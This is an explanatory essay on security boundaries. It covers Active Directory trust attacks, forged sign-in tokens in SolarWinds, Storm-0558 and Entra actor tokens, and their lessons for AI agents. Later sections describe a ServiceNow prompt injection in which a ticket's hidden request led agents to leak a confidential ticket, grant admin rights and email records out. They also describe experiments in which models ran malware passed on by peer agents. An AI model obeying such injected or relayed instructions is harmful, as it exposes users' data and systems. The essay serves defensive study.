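The Microsoft Windows Security Resource Kit's *Autonomy and Isolation in Active Directory* explains that Active Directory domains are not isolated in the way domains were in the earlier Windows NT. An NT administrator had complete control over their own domain and no built-in control over others, so many people reasonably assumed that domains within a forest were also protected from each other. In Microsoft's *Security Boundaries where do they stop and start*, an engineer describes a customer who still thought of the domain as the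 boundary because each domain has its own administrators.

Jonas Bülow Knudsen's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2025), from the security company SpecterOps, describes four ways in which an attacker who controls one domain can take over the rest of the forest. One depends on *security identifiers*, or SIDs, the numbers Windows uses to identify accounts and groups. A ticket lists the SIDs of its user and the user's groups. It can also list the user's old SIDs, so that someone who moves between domains keeps their access. An attacker who controls a domain's key server can add the SID of the forest's top administrators to this history. The other domains trust the key server, so they treat the attacker as an administrator.

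In another attack, a powerful machine in the target domain sends the attacker a ticket that lets them act as that machine. The remaining two attacks use settings that all domains share and that any ordinary domain controller can change. One uses the settings for issuing digital certificates, and the other uses those for applying policies to machines at a given site. Either can give the attacker control in other domains.

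Administrators can turn on a strict filter between two domains to block forged SIDs and delegated tickets. They rarely do so inside a forest, where SpecterOps notes that it is generally not recommended. The filter also doesn't protect the shared settings, which every domain's controllers are authorized to change.

The forest is what Microsoft calls a *security boundary*, a line that outside administrators cannot cross without permission. Microsoft's design guide *Specifying Security and Administrative Boundaries* says that a forest's owners can control the services of every domain in it and read the data there. A company that needs to protect one department from another's administrators therefore has to give that department its own forest.

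Active Directory turns on *SID filtering* by default for trusts between forests. Suppose the workshop and the supplier each have a forest, and the workshop accepts the supplier's users. If a ticket from the supplier contains the SIDs of the supplier's sales team and the workshop's administrators, the filter keeps the sales team's and removes the administrators'. The filter is another form of Lampson and colleagues' limit on names, since it accepts the supplier's forest as an authority only on its own accounts.

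SID filtering also stops trust from passing through a chain of forests. In *Active Directory forest trusts part 2*, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema explains that each forest keeps a list of the domains in the forests it trusts directly. If the haulier trusts the supplier but has no link with the workshop, its list contains none of the workshop's domains, so the filter removes SIDs from those domains. An attacker can still get from the workshop to the haulier, but only by first taking over a machine at the supplier.

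### How the outer boundary failed

Will Schroeder's *Not A Security Boundary* (SpecterOps, November 2018) showed that an attacker in one forest could take over another if the two trusted each other. The attack built on a discovery by his colleague Lee Christensen. It combined four features that were on by default, so it needed no mistake by the victim's administrators.

Windows supports *unconstrained delegation*. When a user connects to a server that has it, the user's computer sends the server the user's general ticket, which lets the server act as that user anywhere. Domain controllers have this right by default. General tickets could also travel from one forest to another. An old printing feature let any signed-in user make a machine connect to another machine of the user's choice, and Windows counted users from a trusted forest as signed-in users.

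An attacker who controlled a suitable server at the supplier could use the printing feature to make the workshop's domain controller connect to that server. The domain controller would send its general ticket, which the attacker could use to copy the credentials of the whole forest.

SID filtering had no effect on this attack. The filter examines what outsiders claim about themselves, but the attacker was using a genuine ticket that the workshop's key server had issued to the workshop's own machine. The domain controller was a confused deputy, since someone with very little authority induced it to give away its own authority.

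Schroeder illustrates the risk with a large company that buys a startup and links their forests. Someone at the startup had set up a test server with unconstrained delegation and forgotten about it. An attacker who takes over that server can then take over the large company. Both forests have the same owner after the purchase, but that doesn't make the server safer.

SpecterOps had reported the problem to Microsoft on 23 October. A week later Microsoft replied that it would not issue a security update but would strengthen the design in a future version of Windows. Schroeder understood the reluctance, because each feature worked as intended and a change was likely to break existing systems. But he objected that Microsoft told customers the forest was a security boundary and would not treat it as one.

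Microsoft changed course the next year. In *Updates to TGT delegation across incoming trusts in Windows Server*, it accepts that if one forest can make security decisions about another's accounts, the boundary between them is broken. Windows had offered a setting to block delegated tickets between forests since 2012, but the default allowed them, and Microsoft now calls that default unsafe. It extended the setting to older versions of Windows in March 2019, then blocked these tickets on new trusts in May and on existing ones in July.

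The delay gave administrators time to find what would stop working. According to AusCERT's *Upcoming Windows Server TGT updates may break authentication* (2019), a notice from an Australian incident response organisation, unconstrained delegation across forests was a common way to manage sign-in. Companies had come to depend on this gap in the boundary between forests. They could turn the old behaviour back on, but Microsoft recommended a form of delegation that limits which services a server can reach on a user's behalf.

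Mollema found another way for attackers to cross from one forest to another, CVE-2020-0665, which Microsoft patched the following year, in February 2020. SID filtering relies on a list of acceptable SIDs. Every 24 hours, the workshop's forest fetched the supplier forest's list of domains and added any new ones to its own list. An attacker who controlled the supplier's forest could therefore add entries to the workshop's list.

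The attacker couldn't claim a domain that the workshop's forest already had. But each Windows server keeps a few local accounts, including an administrator, under its own identifier, which works like a domain's. Active Directory doesn't manage these accounts and had no record of the servers' identifiers. The attacker could announce a "new domain" with the same identifier as one of the workshop's servers and wait for the workshop's forest to accept it. A ticket with the SID of that server's local administrator would then pass the filter, and the server would grant the attacker full control.

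This attack didn't work on domain controllers, but Mollema notes that most domains have a few other servers that control the whole directory. The filter worked as designed, but it failed to stop the attack because the forest it was meant to check supplied part of the list, much as a dishonest Kerberos realm can supply a false path.

### What still crosses

By 2025, attackers had no general way to take over one forest from another through a trust with default settings. SpecterOps therefore changed its attack-mapping software, BloodHound, to treat every trust inside a forest as a route for an attacker, but a trust between forests as a route only if someone has weakened its settings.

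Administrators can weaken these protections mainly by allowing delegated tickets again or by relaxing SID filtering so that it removes only the built-in groups and accounts. Relaxed filtering still stops an attacker from posing as a member of the main administrators' group, but it lets through groups that the company created and some that other software added. These groups often have enough power to take over the forest indirectly.

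By default, users from a trusted forest join the groups "Everyone" and "Authenticated Users". Any permission that an administrator has given to these groups, perhaps with only colleagues in mind, therefore also applies to the other organisation's users. A stricter option, *selective authentication*, makes an administrator name the outside accounts that may reach each machine, but SpecterOps finds that companies seem to use it rarely.

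A one-way trust also allows some access in the opposite direction. The forest whose users gain access creates an account for the link, and the other forest holds the key to that account. If the workshop accepts the supplier's users but not the reverse, an attacker who takes over the workshop can still use this key to sign in at the supplier with basic rights. Knudsen reports that basic rights are often enough to reach full control. They also make possible an attack that SpecterOps could not get to work over a one-way trust in 2018, if the trust allows delegated tickets.

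Administrators have difficulty finding out which settings are in force. Each forest stores its own description of the trust, and the two can conflict. In one of Knudsen's tests, Microsoft's own tool showed delegated tickets as off when they were on.

SpecterOps' *Untrustworthy Trust Builders*, also by Knudsen, describes how members of a built-in Windows group could create a new trust with the unsafe delegation setting already on, though they could not change the setting on an existing trust. The group lets companies set up trusts from other forests without using their most powerful accounts. Microsoft rated the problem as moderate and added a warning to its documentation in March 2025. The immediate danger is small, because SpecterOps checked a number of its customers and found nobody in the group. But staff who manage ordinary accounts can add themselves to it and so gain a route to the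 whole forest.

A trust isn't always necessary, either. A 2025 conference talk, TROOPERS's *Breaking Boundaries*, covered attack paths between forests that have no trust at all.

### Lessons for the ownership rule

This history supports part of the ownership rule. The forest boundary around an organisation protected it better than the domain boundaries inside, and Microsoft eventually repaired the forest boundary after researchers broke it. A company whose partner suffers a break-in is much better off with a default forest trust than with the partner's domain inside its own forest. That protection came from policy checks such as SID filtering, so Active Directory provides no evidence that a person should approve each dealing with an outsider.

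Security was weaker inside the forest. The earlier calculation about Ana's agents assumed that a compromise always spreads, which is nearly true of domains in a forest. Running one domain well therefore does little to protect it if the others are poorly run.

Companies responded by drawing boundaries within their own organisations. Schroeder had advised clients to link separate forests instead of adding domains to one forest. Microsoft also described a design in which administrators' accounts have their own forest. The organisation's other forests accept these administrators, but the administrators' forest doesn't need to accept accounts from them. One organisation owns all the forests, and the boundary between them depends on how much damage each account could do.

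The outer check worked only if no other feature bypassed it. Delegation, printing and the daily update of the domain list all had ordinary purposes, but each helped an attack get around or through the filter. Ana's agents have many such features. The supplier's emails can already get around a human gate on its agent, and a shared document or calendar entry could too. The 2018 attack also suggests checking outgoing connections, because the damage came from a trusted machine that connected to an outside machine and sent its full credentials. If Ana's calendar agent contacts the supplier's system, it should carry a credential that can only book a delivery.

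The comparison is limited because an attacker who takes over a domain controls its key server and can pose as anyone, whereas an attacker who takes over one agent normally gets only what that agent can reach. An agent with narrow permissions is more like an ordinary user account, and Kerberos was designed to keep such accounts separate. A domain controller is more like the program that stores the agents' credentials, such as OpenClaw's gateway. Separating Ana's agents from each other would do little to stop an attacker who had taken over that program.

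## Forged sign-in tokens: SolarWinds, Storm-0558 and Entra actor tokens

A Kerberos key server can make a ticket in anyone's name, but those tickets work mainly on machines belonging to its owner and a few partners. Companies now rent their mail, file storage and travel booking from outside providers. To spare staff a separate password for each, they use *federation*, in which one organisation accepts another's statement of who someone is. One stolen key can then open accounts at many organisations.

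### How federated sign-in works

Suppose Ana's workshop runs an *identity provider*, a server that checks her staff's passwords, and rents its mail from another company. The identity provider has a pair of keys. It signs statements with a private *signing key*, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signatures but can't make new ones. Ana gives the public key to the mail service when she sets up the link. After that, each sign-in has five steps:

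1. Ana opens her mailbox, and the mail service sends her browser to the workshop's identity provider.
2. The identity provider checks her password, and perhaps a code from her phone.
3. It writes a statement with her name, the service she wants and an expiry time, and signs it.
4. Her browser passes the statement to the mail service, which checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. The mail service admits her and gives her browser an *access token*, a digital credential that lets its holder act within a system until it expires or someone revokes it.

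The mail service never receives Ana's password, and it doesn't check with the identity provider that she signed in. Someone who copies the signing key can therefore skip the first two steps and write the statement themselves. According to Microsoft's *Customer Guidance on Recent Nation-State Cyber Attacks* (2020), a forger can put any claims and any lifetime into it. The signature is valid, so the mail service can't distinguish the forged statement from one the identity provider made.

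Later checks don't help either. The mail service may limit which mailboxes each person can open, but it applies those limits to the name in the statement. If the forger has written Ana's name, the service follows its rules and gives the forger everything Ana may see.

The US National Security Agency's advisory *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) does not count this as a flaw in the design of federation. Federation depends on the systems that authenticate users, assign their privileges and sign the statements, and anyone who takes over one of them can abuse the trust that others place in it.

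### SolarWinds: a stolen key at each victim

SolarWinds Orion is a program that monitors an organisation's network. Attackers hid malicious code in one of its components, and SolarWinds distributed the component under its own valid signature. The intrusions had begun by March 2020, and the US government later attributed them to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Customers often gave Orion wide privileges so that it could monitor everything, which made it easier for the attackers to become administrators.

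In some victim organisations, the attackers then stole the signing key. Microsoft notes that organisations typically kept this key on their federation server, where any administrator could read it. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US civilian cyber defence agency, describes the forged statements as "unauthorized but valid tokens". The services that received them trusted the signature. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* explains that nobody checked the claims against the identity provider, which had no record of the sign-ins.

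The attackers could use the forged tokens to get into any service that the victim had set up to accept its signing key, including services run by other companies. CISA's list of likely services includes email, file storage, travel bookings and timecards. The attackers mostly wanted email, and many of the mailboxes they read belonged to IT and security staff, who were the most likely to be looking for them.

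The attackers also made sure they could return without the stolen key, so replacing it would not have removed them. They added their own credentials to applications that already had permission to read mail, and in some cases they changed the victim's settings so that its cloud directory would accept statements signed with their own key. CISA told organisations that found forged tokens to treat their entire identity system as compromised.

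The campaign became public in December 2020, about nine months after it began. The security company FireEye published an analysis of the malicious component, and CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion. Microsoft warned that victims might overlook odd sign-ins because their own trusted key had signed the tokens.

Investigators could still look for mistakes by the forger. Most organisations' tokens last an hour, so one that lasted a day was suspicious, as was one first used at the same time it was issued. A more dependable method was to look for sign-ins that a cloud service had recorded but the identity provider had not. But Microsoft's standard licences included only 90 days of audit logs, so a victim who started looking in mid-December could not see activity from before mid-September.

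Forgery of this kind didn't depend on Orion. CISA investigated cases that showed signs of forged tokens but where it had found no affected Orion software. Schneier's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)* quotes the NSA as saying that attackers had used the technique since at least 2017. Microsoft's incident responders have dealt with several other thefts of signing keys from customers' federation servers.

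### Storm-0558: a consumer key that opened business mail

Each key stolen in the SolarWinds campaign belonged to one victim and worked only with services that accepted that victim's sign-in tokens. Three years later, a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one of Microsoft's own signing keys. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts.

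Microsoft had separate sign-in systems for consumers and businesses, each with its own keys. The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to the consumer system, so tokens signed with it should have given access only to personal mailboxes. But customers had asked for one address where their software could look up the keys for both systems. Microsoft provided it but did not adequately update its token-checking code to distinguish consumer keys from business keys. As a result, Exchange Online, its business mail service, accepted tokens signed with the consumer key.

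The business service checked that the key used to sign the token belonged to Microsoft, but not that the key was authorized for business mail.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing consumer keys that year after the manual procedure led to a major outage. It also had no automatic alert to warn staff that an old key was still active, and it did not compare incoming tokens with a record of the ones it had issued.

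The key and the flaw together let Storm-0558 open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox, but the group was selective. Microsoft identified 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

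The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023, using a log that recorded access to individual mailboxes. Microsoft included this log only in a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. The department's analysts had written their own rule to flag applications that accessed mailboxes in unusual ways. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated the new alerts and the department contacted Microsoft the same day.

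Other victims had much less information. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft then turned on the better logging but couldn't supply earlier records, because it had never collected them for customers without the licence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent its first two days gathering victims' devices, because Microsoft's early advice suggested that someone was stealing tokens from those devices. Microsoft took ten days to work out that the tokens were forged.

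Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, and by March 2024 it had confirmed none of them. It suspects a link to an earlier intrusion but has no direct evidence of that link. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company, and it believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group used the device to capture an access token and enter Microsoft's network as that employee. This is close to what Schroeder warned could happen when a large company buys a startup.

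### Actor tokens: services exempt from the checks

In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, who had earlier found the flaw in SID filtering, discovered a way to impersonate almost anyone in Microsoft's cloud without the kind of stolen key that Storm-0558 needed.

Entra ID is Microsoft's cloud directory, which manages accounts for companies that use services such as Exchange Online. Each customer has a *tenant*, a separate directory of users, groups and applications. Microsoft's services often need to call one another on a user's behalf. For example, if Ana creates a group in Exchange Online, Exchange may have to add that group to her company's directory.

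Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* describes how Exchange acted for users. It first obtained an *actor token*, which Microsoft's sign-in system had signed and which showed that Exchange could act for other people. Exchange then put this token in a second, unsigned message with the identity of the user it was acting for. It could name Ana or her administrator without any evidence that either had asked for anything, so in Lampson and colleagues' terms, Exchange spoke for everyone in the tenant.

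An actor token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it before it expired. It also bypassed a customer's sign-in rules, such as requiring a second form of proof. Microsoft did not log the tokens it issued, and Exchange could write any number of outer messages without contacting the sign-in system. A customer could learn that a token had been used only if the receiving service kept its own records.

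Microsoft meant these tokens for its own services, but some customers ran part of Exchange on their own machines and had a credential that let them request tokens as Exchange. Mollema had such a credential in his test tenant. It should have let him impersonate only users in that tenant, which he already controlled.

The flaw was in the Azure AD Graph, an older interface to the directory. It checked the signature on the actor token but didn't check that the tenant in the outer message was the one the token came from. Mollema changed the tenant as a test and expected the interface to reject the token. It returned an error saying the user couldn't be found, which meant it had accepted the token. When he supplied the identifier of a real user in another of his test tenants, it returned that tenant's data.

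An attacker could have used this flaw to impersonate the top administrator of nearly any tenant, then create accounts and reach the company's mail, files and rented servers. The attacker would have needed the tenant's identifier, which was public, and a user's identifier, which they could have guessed within minutes or hours because Microsoft had numbered users in sequence.

Guest accounts offered a quicker route. If the timber supplier invited Ana into its tenant to see a shared order list, the supplier's directory would hold her identifier from the workshop's tenant. An attacker with access to that directory could read the identifier and act as Ana at the workshop, even though the invitation gave the supplier no access there. The attacker could then use the identifiers of the workshop's own guests to reach their home tenants in the same way. Mollema estimates that an attacker could have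 gathered, within minutes, the information needed to compromise most tenants in the world, but he tested only the individual steps, on his own tenants.

He reported the flaw on 14 July and Microsoft fixed it three days later. The details became public in September as CVE-2025-55241. Microsoft's advisory, *Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited and requiring no action from customers. Microsoft first scored the flaw's severity at 9.0, then raised it to the maximum of 10.0 after correcting an error that had marked the attack as difficult.

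Customers have no good way to check the finding that nobody misused the flaw. The older interface did not log reads, and any record of the token request would have been in the attacker's tenant, so an attacker who only copied user details, group memberships and security policies would have left no trace in the victim's logs. An attacker who changed something would usually have left an audit log entry showing an administrator's account name beside the display name of a Microsoft service, and customers can search for those entries.

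### The exemption inside Microsoft

Of the three cases, the actor tokens come closest to the ownership rule. Microsoft owned every service involved and let those services deal with each other without the checks it applied to customers. This worked for most purposes, but the exemption removed the sign-in rules, much of the logging and the proof that a user was involved. Only the comparison between tenants still kept customers apart. When one old interface omitted that comparison, nothing else could stop an attacker or warn the victim.

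Microsoft had already decided that the exemption was a mistake. *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025), published six days before Mollema's report, describes a campaign against cases in which one of the company's applications can read customer content held by another, and impersonate users, without proof that a user is involved. Kannan, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, says that more than 200 engineers had removed over 1,000 such cases, working on the assumption that an attacker might already be inside. For example, an application that needs a few document sites now gets permission to read only those sites.

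So Microsoft, which has perhaps the most experience of services under one owner, concluded that such services should prove to each other whom they are acting for. The work was expensive, because many of the services needed new architecture, and it was incomplete. Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the actor token flaw went unnoticed throughout Microsoft's wider security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Mollema complains that Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many services still use such tokens. In August 2025 Microsoft stopped customers' credentials from obtaining actor tokens for the older directory interface, but its internal services could still use them there.

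The repair did not address a further risk. In *I'm in your cloud*, a 2026 conference talk, Mollema notes that he had a credential for Exchange in one tenant, whereas Microsoft has one that is valid in every tenant. An attacker who broke into Exchange Online might have been able to use Microsoft's credential against other customers, even if every interface had compared the tenants correctly. That would be much harder than the attack Mollema found.

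### One secret for all of Ana's agents

To apply the ownership rule, Ana's software must recognise her agents. Within one installation, it may rely on a name in a local list, as SemaClaw does. Across several machines, it needs a secret, such as a key that her agents use to sign their messages. The check shows only that the sender has the secret. If an attacker copies it, Ana's software will treat the attacker's agents as hers and let them bypass the human gate for foreign agents.

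The risk depends on how many places hold the secret. Take the 20 agents from the earlier calculation, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise in a given month, and suppose that they all sign with the same key. The chance that an attacker gets the key within *m* months is

1 − 0.99^(20m)

That is 18% after one month and 91% after a year. If a single program held the key and signed for all the agents, with the same 1% monthly risk, the chance after a year would be 11%. But whoever took over that program could still pose as any of the agents.

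Giving each agent its own key reduces what a thief gains, though it doesn't make theft less likely. Someone who steals the mail agent's key can pose only as the mail agent. Under the ownership rule, however, her other agents accept whatever the mail agent asks, so that one key may be all the thief needs. Separate keys help much more if the calendar agent accepts nothing from the mail agent except requests for appointments.

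An attacker with a stolen secret can get past stricter arrangements too. If the calendar agent asked Ana to approve each request, the forged one would appear to come from her mail agent, and she might well approve it. Every arrangement needs keys, including a boundary drawn by task, which requires some way to prove who holds which permission. The practical difference is how much each key can be used to prove. Under the ownership rule, proving that the sender belongs to Ana is enough to get access to everything inside the boundary.

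### Protecting keys and noticing forgeries

Engineers have four main replies to stolen keys and tokens, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

A signing key can be kept in a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that signs what a server sends it but doesn't release the key. Microsoft recommended that customers consider using these modules after SolarWinds, and according to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*, it has since built chips of its own design into its cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that such devices may not be adequate for some very large systems, and recommends isolated storage for keys there. An attacker who controls the server can still make the module sign forged statements, but only until the owner regains the server.

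A system can also tie each token to one machine or session. An ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy, but a *bound token* works only if the sender also proves possession of a key that stays on the original machine, so a copy alone is useless. Binding doesn't stop someone who has the signing key, because they can make a new token and bind it to their own machine.

Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential is useful. But forgers choose how long their own tokens last, so the signing key's lifetime matters most. Storm-0558's key still worked seven years after Microsoft made it. The Board suggests replacing keys automatically, perhaps every month. A key stolen at a random point in the month would then work for about two more weeks on average.

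Independent records can reveal a forged token that looks genuine. Google records a unique number in a database for many of the credentials it issues, so that it can reject any it never issued. The Board notes that this check isn't possible when an outside company's service relies on the provider's tokens. Logs at the receiving end can still help. CISA re-created the later stages of Storm-0558's attack and concluded that the group couldn't have read the mail without adding entries to the mailbox log. The Board therefore recommended that cloud companies give every customer such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

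The three cases would have responded differently to these measures:

| Measure | SolarWinds | Storm-0558 | Actor tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key in hardware | Attackers could not have taken the key away | Might have prevented the theft, whose method is unknown | No effect, since nobody stole a signing key |
| Bound tokens | Little effect on forged tokens | Little effect, but investigators could have ruled out copied tokens sooner | Would not have fixed the missing tenant check |
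| Short lifetimes | A new key would have stopped forgeries made with the old one | The 2016 key would have expired years earlier | An attacker could have requested another token |
| Independent records | Could reveal sign-ins unknown to the identity provider | Revealed the intrusion at the State Department | Would have let customers check for misuse |

None of the four would have closed the actor token flaw, which came from giving one kind of token too much authority. The Board also advised reducing what each key or token can do. It suggests separate keys for individual customers, so that a stolen key exposes only one customer. Mollema's research offers some support for separate keys. He thinks his attack would probably have failed against the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, because those clouds sign tokens with their own keys.

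Amazon's cloud service goes further by having every request carry a signature that authorises only that action. Each of a customer's users or roles has its own key, and the system derives narrower signing keys from it. An attacker who copied a signed request could repeat it but couldn't turn it into a different one. If Ana's agents worked this way, someone who intercepted the mail agent's request to move Thursday's fitting could only repeat it.

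## ServiceNow: agents in one company that recruit each other

In 2025 a researcher showed that one company's AI agents could give confidential data to a user whose only permission was to file a help-desk ticket. By contrast, an attacker needed a stolen key or a special credential to impersonate someone in Microsoft's cloud.

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. People report problems as *tickets*, and the software stores each ticket as a record with rules about who may read or change it. ServiceNow's AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that sort tickets, update records and send email. AppOmni, which sells security for business software, published the attack in November 2025. Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research, had found it earlier that year.

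### How the agents find each other

Now Assist agents can get help from other agents even if nobody has placed them in a shared workflow. If an employee asks for something that one agent can't do alone, the software looks for another agent that can. This depends on three conditions, and ServiceNow's defaults met all of them:

- The language model must support agent discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model, which was the default, and one from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Both supported it.
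- The agents must be on the same team. ServiceNow automatically put all agents that a customer deployed to the same chat assistant into one team.
- The agents must be discoverable. ServiceNow marked each agent as discoverable when the customer published it.

Two components then route the work. The *ReAct engine* passes information between agents and assigns them tasks. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the *Orchestrator* searches the team for the most suitable discoverable one. AppOmni notes that most users, and even administrators, don't know these components exist.

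The Orchestrator therefore selects agents by team, discoverability and suitability. According to AppOmni, the selection doesn't depend on who wrote the text that led to the task. This is close to the ownership rule, since all the agents a company deploys in one place can use each other freely.

### From a ticket to a confidential record

Costello's test used two agents that ServiceNow supplies. One, the sorting agent, reads tickets and summarises them. The other, the record agent, can read, create and update many kinds of records, including tickets. He deployed both to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

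1. The ordinary user files a ticket. Its description includes a request, addressed to any agent that reads it, to copy in the text of another ticket that the user can't open. It suggests getting help from other agents if necessary.
2. The administrator asks the sorting agent to deal with the new ticket.
3. The sorting agent reads the description and treats the request as part of its task, but it has no tool for changing records.
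4. The software looks for an agent that does, and finds the record agent on the same team.
5. The confidential text goes into the new ticket.
6. The ordinary user opens their own ticket and reads it.

AppOmni calls this a *second-order* prompt injection, because the attacker's text stays in a record until somebody else's agent reads it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test.

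The access rules also worked as designed, and the ordinary user could never open the other ticket. But the record agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. By default, Now Assist agents run with the authority of the person who started the conversation. Here that was the administrator, who was allowed to read one ticket and change the other, so the software permitted both actions.

In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a malicious user the administrator role. When the system could send email, he also got them to send the contents of records to outside addresses.

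The ownership rule would have failed at the fourth step, when the software passed the task from the sorting agent to the record agent. Both agents belonged to the company, so the rule would have allowed the request without a check. But the request combined the ordinary user's words with the administrator's authority. The relevant check was whether the ordinary user was allowed to read the confidential ticket, and they were not. Requiring human approval for foreign agents would not have helped, because none took part. The ordinary user could even have been an employee, in which case the whole attack would have come from inside the company.

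### What a team adds to an agent's reach

An agent that works alone can do only what its tools allow and its user is permitted to do. Let *T*₁ be the set of actions that the sorting agent's tools can carry out, and *P* the set of actions that the administrator may take. The sorting agent can then do anything in both sets, written *T*₁ ∩ *P*. If it can call on every member of a team of *k* agents, its reach grows to

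(*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ ∪ … ∪ *T*ₖ) ∩ *P*

where ∪ means that the sets are combined. Whoever steers the sorting agent can potentially use the tools of the most powerful agent on its team, so a company can't judge an agent's risk from its own tools alone.

David C's principle, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, would shrink this set. If *A* is the set of actions that the ticket's author may take, the reach becomes

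(*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ ∪ … ∪ *T*ₖ) ∩ *P* ∩ *A*

Reading the confidential ticket isn't in *A*, so the attack would have failed however large the team was. But help desks often need to do things for people that those people can't do themselves. An agent might, for example, search other employees' tickets to see whether a fault is already known. A company that applied the principle strictly would lose that search unless it made an exception.

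AppOmni doesn't report how often the attack succeeded or whether anyone has used it against a real company, and it sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour. The attacker also has to wait for someone with wide access to use an agent on the ticket, but that does little to protect a help desk, where staff with wide access routinely handle tickets from people with less.

### ServiceNow's reply and the recommended fixes

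ServiceNow told Costello that it intended the agents to behave this way, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello agreed that the software was working as configured. He told The Hacker News that the finding was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI".

OpenClaw's developers make a similar argument when they close reports about agents that stayed within their settings. The argument is stronger for OpenClaw because its developers tell people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways. A help desk can't follow that advice because it exists to accept text from people who lack the administrator's access.

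AppOmni mainly recommends running powerful tools in *supervised mode*, in which the user reviews each action before it happens. It advises this for any tool that can read, create, change or delete records or send email, and says the attack works only when tools run without approval. It also advises customers to leave one setting off, as it is by default, because turning it on makes an agent with even one unsupervised tool run all its tools without supervision.

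Supervised mode requires human approval between agents of the same owner, where the ownership rule would not. This check works only if the administrator notices something wrong. In Costello's test, the administrator had asked for help with a ticket and would have seen a proposal to update that same ticket. If the administrator had approved it without reading the new text, the confidential data would still have been released.

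The other main recommendation is to split agents into teams that each contain only the agents one task needs. The sorting agent would then be on a team without the record agent, so the record agent's tools would no longer be part of the formula above. AppOmni accepts that text in a ticket could still redirect the sorting agent, but says the damage would be limited to what its smaller team can do. Some tasks need both reading and writing, however. A team that merges duplicate tickets has to read one and write to another, so it would still need supervision or a check on what each ticket's author may see.

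AppOmni also advises companies to compare what a user asked for with the tools the agents then used. For example, an agent asked only to sort a ticket has no obvious reason to copy text from another ticket. This monitoring can reveal an attack quickly, but unless it can stop an action in progress, the attacker may already have read the data.

### Experiments with requests from other agents

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, measured how readily models act on requests from other agents. In July 2025 they tried to get 18 models to install malicious software on a test computer, through three routes:

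- **Direct injection:** a message from the user contains the malicious command.
- **Poisoned document:** a well-meaning user asks a question, and the agent looks for the answer in a document where an attacker has hidden the command in tiny white text.
- **Peer request:** one agent reads the poisoned document but can't run commands, so it asks another agent that can.

Direct injection worked on 17 of the 18 models, poisoned documents on 15, and requests from a peer agent on all 18. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the poisoned documents but ran the malicious command when another agent passed it on.

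These figures make the attacks look more reliable than they were. Lupinacci and colleagues wrote six versions of the malicious text and tried each up to three times per route. They counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded, so 100% means that every model failed at least once. Their detailed results show how many of the six versions worked on each model:

| Model | Direct injection | Poisoned document | Peer request |
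|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All 18 models | about 74% | about 58% | about 81% |

Across all the models, peer requests succeeded only slightly more often than direct injection. The difference was much larger for the models that were best at resisting the other attacks. Llama 4 refused every malicious request from a user or a document, but four of the six versions succeeded when they came from another agent. A company that chose its model for its resistance to ordinary prompt injection would have gained little protection against attacks passed between its own agents.

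Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply looser standards to requests from other agents than to requests from people. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because it changed more than the sender. The original malicious text surrounded the command with demands for urgency or told the model to disregard what it knew. The agent that ran the command received only the command, so it may have complied because the suspicious wording was gone, not because the request came from an agent. Its instructions also told it to expect requests from other agents for specific operations. A cleaner test would send the same bare command once from a user and once from an agent.

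Both explanations count against the ownership rule. If models trust other agents too readily, a boundary that lets those agents communicate freely makes the problem worse. If the wording matters more, the agent that receives a request has less evidence of an attack than the agent that read the original document, so its judgment is a poor defense.

The experiment's conditions were also very permissive. The agents could run any command that an ordinary user of the computer could, and their only security instruction was to work "efficiently and securely". In the direct attacks, five models recognised that the request was malicious and carried it out anyway. Lupinacci and colleagues think that models treat having a tool as permission to use it.

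The researchers repeated the attacks on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a tool meant only to test whether another computer was reachable. Direct injection and poisoned documents still worked, because the models passed the tool an address with a malicious command attached. But the peer request failed on all three models, because the agent with the tool took only the address from the message. When the researchers replaced the tool with a file-search program that could also start other programs, the peer request worked on all three.

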